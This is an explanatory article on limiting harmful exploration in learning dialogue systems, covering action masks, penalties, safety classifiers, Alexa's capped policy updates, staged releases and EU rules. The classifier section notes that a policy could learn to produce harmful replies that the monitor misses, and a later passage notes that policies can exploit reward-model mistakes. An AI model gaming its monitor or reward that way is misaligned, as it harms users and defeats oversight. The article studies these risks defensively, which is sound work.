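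Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, prove that the masked update is the correct one for the masked policy. They also tested a learner that chose actions with the mask but updated without it, in a simplified strategy game where it had to send a worker to collect resources. On the largest map, this learner needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, against 18% for one that used the mask for both, and its policy changed much more abruptly between updates. Its final scores were mostly about as good, and on the smallest map they were better. In a live service, however, callers would have to put up with a partly trained policy for longer.

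### From NJFun to Hybrid Code Networks

NJFun had no separate mask, but limiting it to two possible actions in each of 42 states had the same effect. Its designers offered a choice only where experts disagreed about which action was better. For example, the system could open with "How may I help you?" or ask the caller to name an activity, and it could confirm what it had heard or move on. The designers fixed the action in the other 20 states. They saw no reason, for instance, to let the system say goodbye at the start of a call, as a system in some earlier simulations could.

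During training, 54 people made 311 complete calls to the system, which chose its actions at random. In 52% of the calls, it searched the database for exactly the activity, place and time in the caller's task. Singh and colleagues then installed the learned policy, and in 124 calls from 21 other people the rate was 64%. The improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059), but a measure that gave credit for partly correct searches did improve significantly. Callers' opinions of the system hardly changed. The gain came entirely from each person's last four tasks, where completion rose from 46% to 69%. On the first two tasks, it fell from 66% to 55%. That drop could be chance, but the learned policy may suit people who already know the system.

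The 52% is the more relevant figure for exploration risk. The random policy in the 2011 Cambridge trial, which had no such restrictions, gave callers everything they needed in 17.7% of calls. The tasks and speech recognisers differed, so the comparison is loose, but choosing at random evidently does much less damage when every option is sensible. The restrictions also left the system something useful to learn. Singh and colleagues estimated that the learned policy would beat four of five standard hand-designed strategies, though each estimate came from no more than 15 calls.

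A person can write out two choices for each of 42 states by hand. For larger systems, *Integrating expert knowledge into POMDP optimization for spoken dialog systems* (Williams, 2008) uses an ordinary hand-written dialogue program to produce the list. The program runs alongside the learner and, on each turn, outputs one or more actions that satisfy its rules. The learner then picks the one with the highest estimated value.

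Williams tried limiting the permitted actions on a telephone service at AT&T that connected callers to any of 50,000 employees. On the first turn, the system could only ask for a name. It could ask for a city only if several employees shared the name, and for a type of phone only if the employee had both an office phone and a mobile. It could transfer the call only after trying to confirm the name. The learner lost 1 point for each action, and gained 20 points for a correct transfer or lost 20 for a wrong one.

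In simulation, Williams compared the original hand-written program, a learner with free choice of all actions, and a learner restricted to the nominated ones. He trained the learners on between 10 and 10,000 simulated conversations, ten times at each size. With enough training, both learners completed more tasks than the hand-written program and reached about the same level. The restricted learner reached it after far fewer conversations, and its results varied less from run to run. The rules therefore did not reduce final performance, and they would have spared callers many of the worst attempts if the training had been live. AT&T's researchers then installed a policy trained on 10,000 simulated conversations on their internal phone system, where it ran alongside the old one.

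Williams also points out that the learner saw only five features of the conversation, while the program's rules could depend on others. Two situations that looked identical to the learner could therefore permit different actions, which can distort its estimates of future reward. Nine years later, *Hybrid Code Networks* reduces this problem by giving the neural network the mask of available actions as an input.

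Williams and colleagues tested that system on two sets of restaurant conversations, one artificial and one recorded with paid users. The system chose among 16 sentence templates and operations in the artificial set and 58 in the recorded one. The mask encoded common sense. For example, the system could offer a restaurant only after receiving database results, and it could not ask for information it already had. All the hand-written code for the recorded set, including the mask, came to about 250 lines.

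On the artificial set, the system predicted every turn correctly with or without the mask, but the mask reduced the number of training conversations it needed. On the recorded set, the mask didn't help. Accuracy per turn fell from 54.0% to 53.1% with the mask, and from 55.6% to 52.7% in a version with richer information about word meanings. These tests measured how closely the system copied recorded behaviour, and the recorded systems didn't always follow common sense. They sometimes told a user, without consulting the database, that no restaurant matched. A small loss of accuracy on such a test may therefore be a poor guide to how well callers would fare.

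The researchers also trained a 14-action phone dialler by reinforcement learning on simulated users. Its mask prevented it from placing a call before it had found a number. They report that removing the mask slowed learning, but give no figures.

More recent systems also use masks for combinations of actions. The system in *Dialogue Strategy Adaptation to New Action Sets Using Multi-dimensional Modelling* (2022) can produce several dialogue acts in one turn, but its mask allows only a single act or one kind of pair, in which the system repeats what it understood while making an offer or asking a question.

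### Why a ban protects callers better than a penalty

A penalty comes only after the act, so the system in the earlier example charged seven callers before it changed its choice. A mask would have prevented all seven charges.

The difference is greater if the learner keeps exploring at random, because a penalty does not reduce the 490 harmful conversations in every 10,000 that the random draws cause. A perfect ban prevents all of them at any exploration rate, and a ban that misses 5% of the cases leaves about 25. That is still fewer than the 50 or so that remain after cutting the exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.01, which also slows the learning.

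The figure of 25 depends on the misses being random, but real gaps in a list rarely are. If the bank's rule omits joint accounts, it gives no protection to any caller who has one.

*Absolutist AI* (2023) argues for absolute bans on the grounds that a catastrophic act has almost no chance of being the best one, so a system that never tries it misses almost nothing worth learning.

The argument that a ban loses little reward is convincing for an action such as charging a card without permission. It is less convincing for the bank that reads out balances early, because callers rate that highly. A ban there does reduce the system's reward, and the bank should accept the loss because the reward doesn't reflect the law. A ban also doesn't depend on a correctly designed reward, which is probably a stronger argument for it than the small loss of reward.

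Williams makes a related objection, that a penalty creates a preference when the company wants a constraint. His dialler earned 40 points more for a correct transfer than for a wrong one, so a 5-point penalty for breaking a rule would have been too small whenever breaking it raised the chance of a correct transfer by more than 12.5 percentage points. The designer could set the penalty at 500, but would then have to check that such a large number didn't distort everything else the system learned.

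Large penalties did that in a game used by Huang and Ontañón, who compared masking invalid moves with penalizing each one by 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1. They tested each option on four map sizes, with four training runs per size. A score of 40 counted as solving the task.

| Map | Score with mask | Score with the best penalty | Score after removing the mask | Invalid choices of unit per game after removing the mask |
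|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 63.6 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 | 128.8 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 | 165.1 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 | 150.1 |

Most learners with a penalty learned to avoid invalid moves, but on the three larger maps they learned almost nothing else. With a penalty of 1, even the learner on the smallest map scored zero.

The difference would be smaller in a dialogue system than in the game. On the game's largest map, only two of the 576 squares held a unit that the learner could usefully command, so nearly every random move was invalid. A restaurant dialogue system might exclude only one or two of its sixteen actions in a given state, so a penalty for choosing excluded actions would interfere much less with learning.

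The last two columns of the table describe learners that trained with the mask and then played without it. On the larger maps, they made well over 100 invalid choices in a game of at most 200 steps. A policy that trains behind a mask doesn't learn to avoid the excluded actions because it gets no feedback on them. If a software update drops the mask, or a renamed database field stops a rule from matching, the bank's policy may start reading out balances immediately. A developer can guard against this by letting the policy try the forbidden actions on a simulated user, penalising them there, and also masking them in the live service.

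### Actions that nobody listed

Prohibited-action and permitted-action lists use the same mask, but a permitted-action list also blocks actions that nobody thought about, which a prohibited-action list allows.

Suppose the restaurant service gets a seventeenth action, "send the booking details by text message", and nobody updates the lists. With a prohibited-action list, the learner can immediately try the action in every state, including states where the system has misheard the phone number and will text a stranger. A permitted-action list prevents the learner from using it until somebody decides which states to allow it in.

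A designer writing a prohibited-action list is likely to miss some actions that should be prohibited, because so many situations can arise in a dialogue. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, estimates that a designer can think through something like 100 or 1,000 of them, a tiny fraction of the total. In the rest, the list's effectiveness depends on how well the designer can imagine what could go wrong.

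A permitted-action list prevents the learner from discovering anything the list's designers hadn't already thought reasonable. If the restaurant service had permitted only what its three rules did, the learner could never have found the benefit of asking for the area first. NJFun had the same limitation by design. It asked for activity, place and time in a fixed order, at most twice each, so training could not have shown whether a different order worked better.

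A developer can choose the default separately for each kind of action. Questions and confirmations do little harm, so the system can allow them unless a rule excludes them, leaving the learner free to find better ways of using them. Actions that cost money, disclose information or can't be undone are better excluded by default. "Charge the card" would then be available only in states where the caller has passed the identity check, heard the amount and agreed to it.

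### Who writes the rules

In the commercial telephone systems that Williams describes in his 2010 chapter, a dialogue designer plans the conversation by hand, and the company needs a guarantee that the system will follow its business rules. For example, a service might always have to verify a caller's password before it allows a transfer of funds. The designer already writes a program that outputs one action per turn. Williams considers it fairly easy for professional developers to change the program to output a list of permitted actions instead.

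The people who write the rules need not be machine-learning researchers. Customer-support professionals at Microsoft wrote the rules for the company's text-based support service, which Williams and colleagues used for another test. Despite the professionals' experience, their rules selected the right action throughout in only 64.9% of test conversations about forgotten passwords and 42.1% of those about blocked accounts. Those rules picked the next action instead of excluding bad ones, which is harder, but a list of exclusions written by the same people could also contain mistakes. The researchers wrote no mask for this service because any of its questions could reasonably follow any other.

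A bank or clinic would start its lists from law, professional guidance and company policy, and add rules after incidents. Someone must then turn each requirement into a condition that the software can test. "Verify the password before a transfer" converts directly, because the software records whether it has verified the password. "Recommend only products that suit the customer" has no such direct test, so a compliance officer might replace it with a narrower rule, such as requiring answers to five questions about income and debts before any recommendation. The mask can enforce that rule perfectly and still allow a recommendation that doesn't suit the customer.

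### What the rules can't detect

A rule can test only what is in the state. Suppose a medical service has the action "tell the caller to stop taking the tablets". This advice is correct if the manufacturer has recalled the tablets and dangerous if the caller takes them for epilepsy. If the state records neither the recall nor the diagnosis, no rule can distinguish the two callers, and the developer must ban or allow the action for both. Small states, such as NJFun's, make this problem more likely. But Singh and colleagues also kept a fuller record for running the conversation, and a mask can use such a record even if the learner doesn't.

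A series of individually acceptable actions can also cause harm. Asking a caller to repeat something is reasonable, but asking eight times in a row will probably make the caller hang up. With sixteen actions there are more than four billion possible sequences of eight, too many to review individually. The designer can add a counter to the state and exclude "repeat" after the second use, which is in effect what NJFun's limit of two requests per item did. However, such rules only prevent sequences that the designer foresaw. For example, a service might disclose a little harmless information on each turn until the pieces together identify somebody, unless the designer has added a rule about the total disclosed.

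Even a complete set of rules can fail if the state is wrong. Suppose the bank may transfer money only after the caller answers yes to "Shall I go ahead?" If the speech recogniser hears a yes that the caller didn't say, the rule is satisfied and the mask lets the transfer through. Williams's 2010 chapter gives error rates for three kinds of question in commercial AT&T systems:

| Question | Answers recognised correctly | Errors the system accepted as correct |
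|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 92.1% | 1.8% |
| City and state | 77.6% | 4.9% |
| "How may I help you?" | 77.7% | 8.3% |

At the old error rate, as many as 18 in every 1,000 answers to a yes-or-no question could have put a false fact into the state. Recognition has improved since then, and not every error turns a no into a yes. Requiring higher confidence would reduce this number, but the system would also reject more correct answers. Asking twice would help less than it seems to, because a noisy line is likely to cause errors in both answers.

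Rules are safer when they depend on facts that the software can determine with certainty. Williams notes that a dialler can determine exactly how many phone numbers an employee has and how many times it has asked a question. Similarly, a bank's system can check whether the caller typed the correct PIN. Designers should base rules on what the system recorded rather than on what the caller said, wherever such rules are sufficient.

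### When a classifier has to judge the reply

A mask needs a list of actions, which a system that writes free text doesn't have. The nearest equivalent is a classifier, a second model that assesses whether a reply is harmful. The software holds back a flagged reply and either sends a safe one or passes the conversation to a person. A rule about a PIN gives the same result every time, but a classifier gives a probability of harm, so the developer has to choose a threshold for flagging replies. Lowering the threshold reduces misses (harmful replies that get through) but increases false alarms (harmless replies that are flagged).

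Developers often report both kinds of error in a single number, the F1 score. If *C* is the number of harmful replies the classifier catches, *M* the number it misses and *A* the number of false alarms, then

$$F_1=\frac{2C}{2C+M+A}$$

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), an openly available classifier that judges a reply while the system is still writing it, averages 83.3 out of 100 on English test sets. That score means about 40 errors for every 100 harmful replies caught. If half of these errors were misses and half were false alarms, the classifier would miss 20 of 120 harmful replies, or about 17%. Its true miss rate is probably somewhat higher, because *HaloGuard 2.0* reports more misses than false alarms overall.

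*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a score of 79.7 for a different classifier on text replies. That corresponds to about 51 errors per 100 catches and, if half of those errors are misses, a miss rate of about 20%. This classifier doesn't write out its reasoning before classifying a reply, yet it scored slightly better on average than slower ones that do. Its speed matters in a live service because the user has to wait for the check to finish.

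At a miss rate of 17%, about 83 of the 490 harmful conversations would remain, compared with 25 for the leaky ban and none for the perfect one. This comparison slightly overstates the classifier's performance because it assumes that the miss rate stays the same while the policy learns. A flagged reply never reaches the user and so receives no rating, but a harmful reply that gets through may please the user and receive a good one. Over time, the policy could learn to produce more of the harmful replies that the classifier misses.

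False alarms can far outnumber correct flags on a live service, where harmful replies are rare, even if they look manageable on a test set, where harmful replies are common. Suppose a system sends a million replies, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the classifier catches 83% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The classifier then flags 830 harmful replies and nearly 20,000 harmless ones. If every flag brings in a human agent, about 24 of every 25 interventions are unnecessary. If the system instead refuses to answer whenever a reply is flagged, thousands of people with ordinary questions get no answer.

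Many false alarms come from words that sound alarming out of context. When Henderson and colleagues ran a hate-speech classifier over technical-support conversations in 2017, it flagged "killing" a process, the normal term for stopping a program. Developers still test for such mistakes; *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), for example, includes a separate test on harmless requests that contain language usually associated with harm. In a medical service, where overdoses and bleeding are everyday subjects, these mistakes could block a large share of the useful replies.

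A classifier's verdict can also depend on material unrelated to the reply. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) gave classifiers the same reply twice, once with the user's question alone and once with the question plus documents the system had looked up. Some verdicts changed, and the researchers checked 150 of these reversals by hand, 30 for each classifier. Adding documents does not change what an action mask permits unless one of its rules mentions them.

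Checking the user's question is easier than checking the reply. The input version of *HaloGuard 2.0*, at the same size, averages 90.9 on its test sets of questions, and on the three test sets that label both questions and replies, replies were harder to judge. But a filter on questions won't stop an exploring system from giving a dangerous answer to an innocent question. Such a filter can also make the response to a dangerous question worse. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), which put general-purpose filters in front of language models and gave them high-risk medical questions, found that a filter can block a question before the model can write a good refusal suited to it. For someone asking about a dangerous dose, a refusal that explains the danger and says where to get help is much more useful than a standard message that the system can't answer.

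## Exploration limits in commercial voice assistants

Lists of permitted actions are hard to maintain when an assistant can send a request to any of thousands of skills, the separate programs that play music, answer questions or place orders. Researchers on Amazon's Alexa team instead let the policy learn from customers' requests but capped how far each new version could depart from the one already in service. Their papers date from 2019 to 2023, before this kind of product moved to large language models.

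The earliest of these systems learned from customers who reworded a failed request and succeeded, so they needed no exploratory actions. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (2019) describes software that pooled these corrections across millions of users and used them to rewrite later customers' requests. It reports over 30% less friction for customers and 11.8 wins for every loss. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022) describes a successor that Amazon refreshed daily and that reduced defects by up to 31.22% in live tests. But this approach finds only the solutions that customers discover themselves, and many people give up instead of rewording.

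### Routing a request and learning from the log

Kachuee, Nam and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, let the routing policy try other skills. When a customer says "get some cheeto puffs", the understanding component produces several ranked interpretations, and the routing policy picks one of them and a skill to reply. The older policy sent this request to a question-answering skill, while the learned one sent it to shopping. The learned policy also made new mistakes, such as sending "play announcement" to the skill that fetches messages.

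The learner treats each request as a separate decision, with no later states to plan for, a set-up known as a contextual bandit. The log records the chosen skill and a reward that estimates the customer's satisfaction. To estimate how a new policy Π would have done, the researchers reweight the log of the old policy Π₀:

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,\frac{\Pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\Pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}$$

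Here *xᵢ* is a request with its context, *aᵢ* the logged choice, *rᵢ* its reward and *N* the number of requests. A choice counts for more if the new policy would make it more often than the old one did.

Suppose the old policy sent 95 of 100 similar requests to skill A, where 57 succeeded, and 5 to skill B, where 4 succeeded. A new policy would send half to each. A success with A then counts as 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and a success with B counts as 0.5/0.05 = 10. The new policy's estimated success rate is (30 + 40)/100 = 70%, against 61% for the old policy. If one more request to skill B had failed, both figures would have been 60%, and the new policy would have shown no advantage.

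The policy stays fixed between updates, so it repeats a bad choice with every customer until the next version. That is a good reason to limit what each version can change.

### Capping the change in each update

Kachuee and colleagues trained two models, one that copies the current policy and one that seeks reward. For each kind of request, they measured how often the reward-seeking model agreed with the current policy (κ) and set a minimum rate of agreement (κ̃). If κ is too low, the copying model handles this share of the requests:

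$$\frac{\tilde\kappa-\kappa}{1-\kappa}$$

If the reward-seeking model's agreement rate is 80% and the required minimum is 99%, the copying model gets 0.19/0.20, or 95%, of the requests. The reward-seeking model gets the other 5% and changes the decision on a fifth of them, so 1% of decisions change overall.

A trial with about six million customers tested four weekly versions of the policy, with a minimum of 90% agreement with the original policy for each kind of request. Offline estimates put overall agreement at 98.06% for the first version and 97.71% for the fourth. At 97.71%, the assistant would route about 900,000 of every 40 million requests differently. In only about 50,000 of those would the policy randomly pick an option other than its top-ranked choice.

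The average reward generally rose, but the fourth version did worse than the third. The offline evaluation had predicted this drop. It was within the tolerance that Amazon's experts had set, so the release went ahead.

This design has a weakness, because the reward-seeking model learns without taking the cap into account. Kachuee and Lee (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems*, built the cap into training instead. They count any departure from the current policy as exploration, even if the new policy expects it to work better. They measure agreement, or replication, on a request *x* as

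$$R(x)=1-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a\bigl|\Pi(a\mid x)-\Pi_0(a\mid x)\bigr|$$

If the current policy gives shopping 0.9 and knowledge 0.1, and the new one gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the differences add up to 0.4 and replication is 0.8. An expert sets a minimum and a maximum for each domain *k*, and training looks for the policy with the best estimated reward that satisfies

$$c_k^{\min}\le R(x)\le c_k^{\max}$$

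The most detailed of their three sets of limits was:

| Domain | Minimum replication | Maximum replication |
|---|---|---|
| Home automation, shopping, notifications | 99% | 100% |
| Music | 90% | 97% |
| Knowledge | 80% | 95% |
| Everything else | 98% | 100% |

The maximum for knowledge requests requires the new policy to shift at least 5% of its probability to different choices. A company can accept this for knowledge requests, where a mistake produces a poor answer, but less easily for shopping, where a mistake costs money.

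Training turns the limits into penalties. If *L* is the negative of the estimated reward, the quantity to minimise is the average of

$$L+e^{u_k}\max\bigl(0,\,c_k^{\min}-R(x)\bigr)+e^{v_k}\max\bigl(0,\,R(x)-c_k^{\max}\bigr)$$

The weights *u* and *v* set how much a breach in each domain matters, and they are difficult to choose. A standard method, called minimax, keeps raising them for as long as any breach remains, and its results depend heavily on how fast they rise. Kachuee and Lee's method, called meta-gradient, adjusts them during training:

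1. Copy the policy and update the copy on one batch of requests, using the current weights.
2. Measure the copy's breaches on a second batch, giving small domains as much influence as large ones.
3. Move the weights in the direction that would have reduced those breaches.
4. Update the real policy with the new weights.

They trained on data from 27 domains, taken from a log of about 40 million requests. With the limits above, the offline results were:

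| Method | Estimated reward, normalised | Reduction in breaches, averaged over requests | Reduction in breaches, averaged over domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 89.45% | None | None |
| Fixed penalty | 88.36% | 65.24% | 28.37% |
| Minimax | 88.11% | 81.50% | 61.51% |
| Meta-gradient | 88.41% | 89.95% | 78.23% |

The constraint lowered estimated reward by about one point. The actual loss may be smaller, since the estimate for the unconstrained policy is least reliable where that policy departs furthest from the log. Averaged across domains, even the best method left about a fifth of the breaches. These limits only penalize breaches during training, whereas an action mask prevents every excluded choice.

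Each method had a one-week live trial with about six million customers, half of them in a control group. Both aimed for 99% replication. The two-model method reached 98.13%, with no significant change in reward. The meta-gradient method reached 99.11%, had 38.05% fewer breaches and raised the reward by 0.19%. This gain is small, since Kachuee and colleagues call 1% significant in such a highly tuned system, but the policy still improved under a tighter cap. The constrained methods needed two to three times as much computing for training.

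A cap on each update doesn't limit the total change over time. If each weekly update altered a random 1% of decisions, the policy would match the original on only about 59% of requests after a year. The cap also applies equally to harmless and harmful changes, and experts have to pick the percentages. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) addresses the last two problems by using data from a safe policy to determine how far a new policy can depart from it while keeping a chosen measure of harm within a declared tolerance. The paper's experiments include question answering but not voice assistants.

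### Why averages miss damage to a small group

Suppose an assistant handles 40 million requests a week, and one in a thousand concerns medication reminders. A new policy cuts the success rate for reminders from 90% to 10% and raises it by 0.1 percentage points for all other requests. The reminders lower the overall success rate by 0.08 points, but the gains elsewhere still raise it by about 0.02 points on balance. Judged by that average, the release looks like an improvement, even though 32,000 more reminder requests fail every week.

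Checking each domain separately can miss damage confined to a small part of a domain. Reminders might account for only 1% of decisions in a large notifications domain, so a policy that replicates 99% of the domain's decisions could still change every decision about reminders. The satisfaction estimate can also be unreliable for such a narrow group of requests.

*Scalable and Safe Remediation of Defective Actions in Self-Learning Conversational Systems* (Ahuja, Kachuee and colleagues, 2023) describes testing each new policy on individual requests from past incidents. Each fault report includes a few requests that the policy handled wrongly, called regression samples, and usually some progression samples, which show the correct behaviour. Engineers first add a hot-fix, a hand-written rule that stops the learned policy from handling matching requests. They keep the samples to test later versions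 of the policy.

The hot-fix is not enough by itself because its conditions can depend on the policy's output. After an update, the policy may respond slightly differently, so the rule no longer matches and the old fault returns. Before each release, the software replays every sample and calculates two probabilities. *P(C)* is its certainty that the new policy gets the sample wrong, and *P(Q)* is the chance that the request reaches the policy instead of a hot-fix. The probability that both happen is at least

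$$P(C)+P(Q)-1$$

If this minimum exceeds a set threshold, the sample fails the check, and operators have to update the hot-fix before the release can pass. If a failure is 93% certain and the request has a 99% chance of reaching the policy, the minimum is 92%. If the failure is 99% certain but the request has only a 5% chance of reaching the policy, the minimum is 4%, which would be below a reasonable threshold.

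Ahuja and colleagues chose the minimum to avoid blocking releases unnecessarily, but this choice makes the check lenient. At 60% and 40%, the minimum is zero and the software skips the sample, even though the true probability could be as high as 40%. A stricter operator could use the maximum for faults that involve payments or safety.

To eventually retire the hot-fixes, the researchers also added the samples to the training data, with the highest reward for correct behaviour and the lowest for the reported mistakes. They made noisy variants of each sample and gave this material a fifth of the weight in training. One update corrected 70.0% of the training samples that the earlier policy had failed (71.42% of the regression samples and 66.6% of the progression samples). The new policy also handled all of the held-out test samples.

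These results come from only about 50 samples, drawn from 10 to 15 faults. The percentages are consistent with as few as ten failing samples, with five of seven corrected in one group and two of three in the other. In a live test, the average reward was 87.80% with the extra training and 87.81% without it. Ahuja and colleagues take this as evidence of negligible side effects, but an average could hide new damage to another small group. The gate also protects customers only from faults that someone has already experienced and reported.

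### Offline evaluation, staged release and rollback

Kachuee and colleagues wanted to release frequent updates without a long live comparison each time. If an update fails the offline checks, the software aborts the release and a person investigates. Otherwise the new policy goes into service automatically, and the company monitors its results. A more cautious operator would add a small live test:

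1. Estimate the new policy's reward and its rate of change from the log, overall and for each kind of request.
2. Replay the samples from past incidents.
3. Give the new policy to a random 1% of users and keep a comparable group on the old one.
4. Compare complaints, failures and dangerous acts between the groups, then widen the release in stages.
5. Return everyone to the old policy if a measure crosses a limit set beforehand.

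Offline estimates are better at ranking policies than at predicting their exact results. In Kachuee and colleagues' trial, the estimates correlated well with live rewards (0.89) but differed from them in absolute level. They are therefore suitable for rejecting a bad candidate policy, while the live stages show how customers respond.

For an assistant with 10 million weekly users who make 20 requests each, releasing a new policy to 1% of users exposes 100,000 people to it and covers two million requests a week. If the policy takes a harmful action once in 10,000 requests, it does so about 200 times that week, compared with 20,000 in a full release. If the harmful action happens once in 10 million requests, there is an 82% chance that it never occurs in the 1% group that week. The full release would then produce about 20 a week, so monitoring has to continue after the last stage.

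Rolling back to the old policy in step 5 stops further harm but does not cancel orders already placed or recall messages already sent. The operator also has to keep the old policy ready to run. A hot-fix works as a partial rollback, which is useful when the new version has broken one kind of request and improved the rest.

### Google's conversation planner

Google kept the learning away from live customers. *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Ryu and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner built for conversations about animals in Google Assistant. Programs called content providers propose up to 30 candidate sentences, such as a fact about lions, a penguin's call or a quiz question. The planner picks one, receives new candidates, and continues until the reply is complete. Another model then joins the pieces into natural speech. This resembles a list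 of permitted actions that the providers rebuild at every step, so even when the planner chooses poorly, it can only pick something a provider proposed.

About a dozen paid evaluators held roughly 20,000 conversations with an earlier planner and rated its sentences from −3 to 7. The new planner learned from about 150,000 of these ratings by offline Q-learning. Its update took the maximum only over candidates that the providers had proposed at the next step, for the same reason that a masked learner must leave excluded actions out of its update.

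In December 2021 and January 2022, Google gave eight learned versions to small random groups of users. It compared them with a planner that had learned from the evaluators' ratings to pick the best sentence for the moment, without planning ahead. The table shows the changes for the most successful version and for one that trained its language model and its value estimates together:

| Measure | Most successful version | Jointly trained version |
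|---|---|---|
| Conversation length | +30% | −0.7% |
| Cooperative replies to the assistant's questions | +8% | −8% |
| Uncooperative replies | +112% | +41% |
| Explicit positive feedback | +32% | −6% |
| Explicit negative feedback | −18% | +27% |

Before the live comparison, paid raters held 200 conversations with each model. They gave the eventual winner 5.17, the lowest score of ten models, and the jointly trained version 6.53, the highest. Releasing the raters' favourite without a live comparison would have been a mistake. However, the comparison was itself a form of exploration, over whole policies instead of single actions, and users of the weaker versions had worse conversations.

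Longer conversations are weak evidence of a better service. The winning version ended 20% more of its turns with a question, which naturally prolongs a conversation, and the share of its questions that received a cooperative reply fell by 9.5%. Cohen and colleagues argue that a refusal helps the planner determine what the user wants. The changes in explicit feedback support their argument, though such feedback was about a tenth as common as other follow-ups. Google then fully deployed this version in a domain where a bad choice does little harm.

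*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier system that also explored only in simulation. The system competed in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's university competition for chatbots that hold casual conversations. It generated candidate replies with 22 models, and a learned policy chose among them. The best policy was trained in a simulator built from recorded conversations, where it picked a random reply 10% of the time. In the first live test, which collected more than a thousand ratings in total, users gave this policy an average of 3.15 out of 5. Five other policies averaged 2.74 to 2.86, and all the teams in the semi-finals averaged 2.92. In the second test it scored 2.92 against 3.06 for a more cautious policy, and in the third it scored 3.06 against 3.03. Neither difference was significant. The researchers suggest that the audience had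 changed, with fewer children and higher expectations. A policy that does best in one live test may therefore need to be tested again when its users change.

These systems now belong to an earlier generation. Amazon announced Alexa+, which uses large language models, in February 2025. The following month, Google said Gemini would replace Google Assistant on most phones. The older systems' caps and candidate lists may not have carried over to products that can generate their own replies.

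### European rules for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act allows systems to learn after release. Its definition of an AI system, quoted in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, covers those that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The duties depend mainly on what the system is used for. The law firm CMS classes chatbots as limited-risk, which means they must disclose that the user is talking to an AI system. A system may count as high-risk if it is used in an area listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness or sorting emergency calls. A bank's telephone system that helps decide on loans could therefore qualify, but a restaurant guide would not.

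The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has two provisions for high-risk systems that keep learning. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. A routing policy that trains on the log of its own choices creates this kind of feedback loop. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. Changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment.

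Article 43 therefore gives a provider a reason to set learning limits before release. A minimum of 99% replication in each domain is precise enough to document, but a regulator might reasonably ask which decisions the other 1% could affect.

Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them in use. According to Recital 155, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this monitoring is key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented AI Act including monitoring requirements for Article 6(1) "high-risk AI systems"*. The Act exempts research and testing before release, which can include practice on a user simulator, but the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, such as a trial on live callers.

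The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amendments that the EU adopted on 8 July 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

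## Live learning in chatbots built on large language models

The chatbots that replaced those voice assistants write their own replies, and they are already competent when they start learning from users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order for ChatGPT. The company takes a model trained on a huge body of text, fine-tunes it on ideal responses from people or existing models, and then applies reinforcement learning. By that point the model can hold a sensible conversation, and most of its trial and error takes place before release.

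### Sampling as exploration

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *zᵢ*. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature *T* controls how varied the replies are. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at *T* = 1. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used *T* = 0.6 to generate training replies, which would lower the less likely token's probability to about 2.5%. Each token affects the ones after it, so one early difference can lead to a completely different reply.

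During reinforcement learning, these varied replies are the experiments. One common method, group relative policy optimization, repeats three steps:

1. The model writes several replies to the same prompt.
2. A reward model, which predicts how people would judge a reply, scores each one.
3. The update makes replies that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

If four replies score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the update favours the first and discourages the last. If all four score 0.6, the model learns nothing from that prompt, so the scores need to vary. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe using a variant of this method for Meta's chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They favoured prompts whose replies varied widely in score. Picking the prompts with the lowest average scores had worked badly, because long conversations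 scored low whatever their quality, and role-play and romantic chats made up four times their proper share of the prompts picked.

Researchers often call this training "online" because the current model writes the replies it learns from, but it doesn't have to involve live users. A reward model that scores replies before release has much the same role as a user simulator, and the policy can likewise exploit its mistakes.

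### The risks that remain after release

Because modern chatbots are trained before release, they make most of their bad attempts where users don't see them, and users never have to face anything like the random policy of the 2011 Cambridge trial. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of the Meta AI assistant for about 10,000 steps, with four candidate replies per prompt. If each step covered 128 prompts, the model wrote about five million candidates, none of which had to reach a user.

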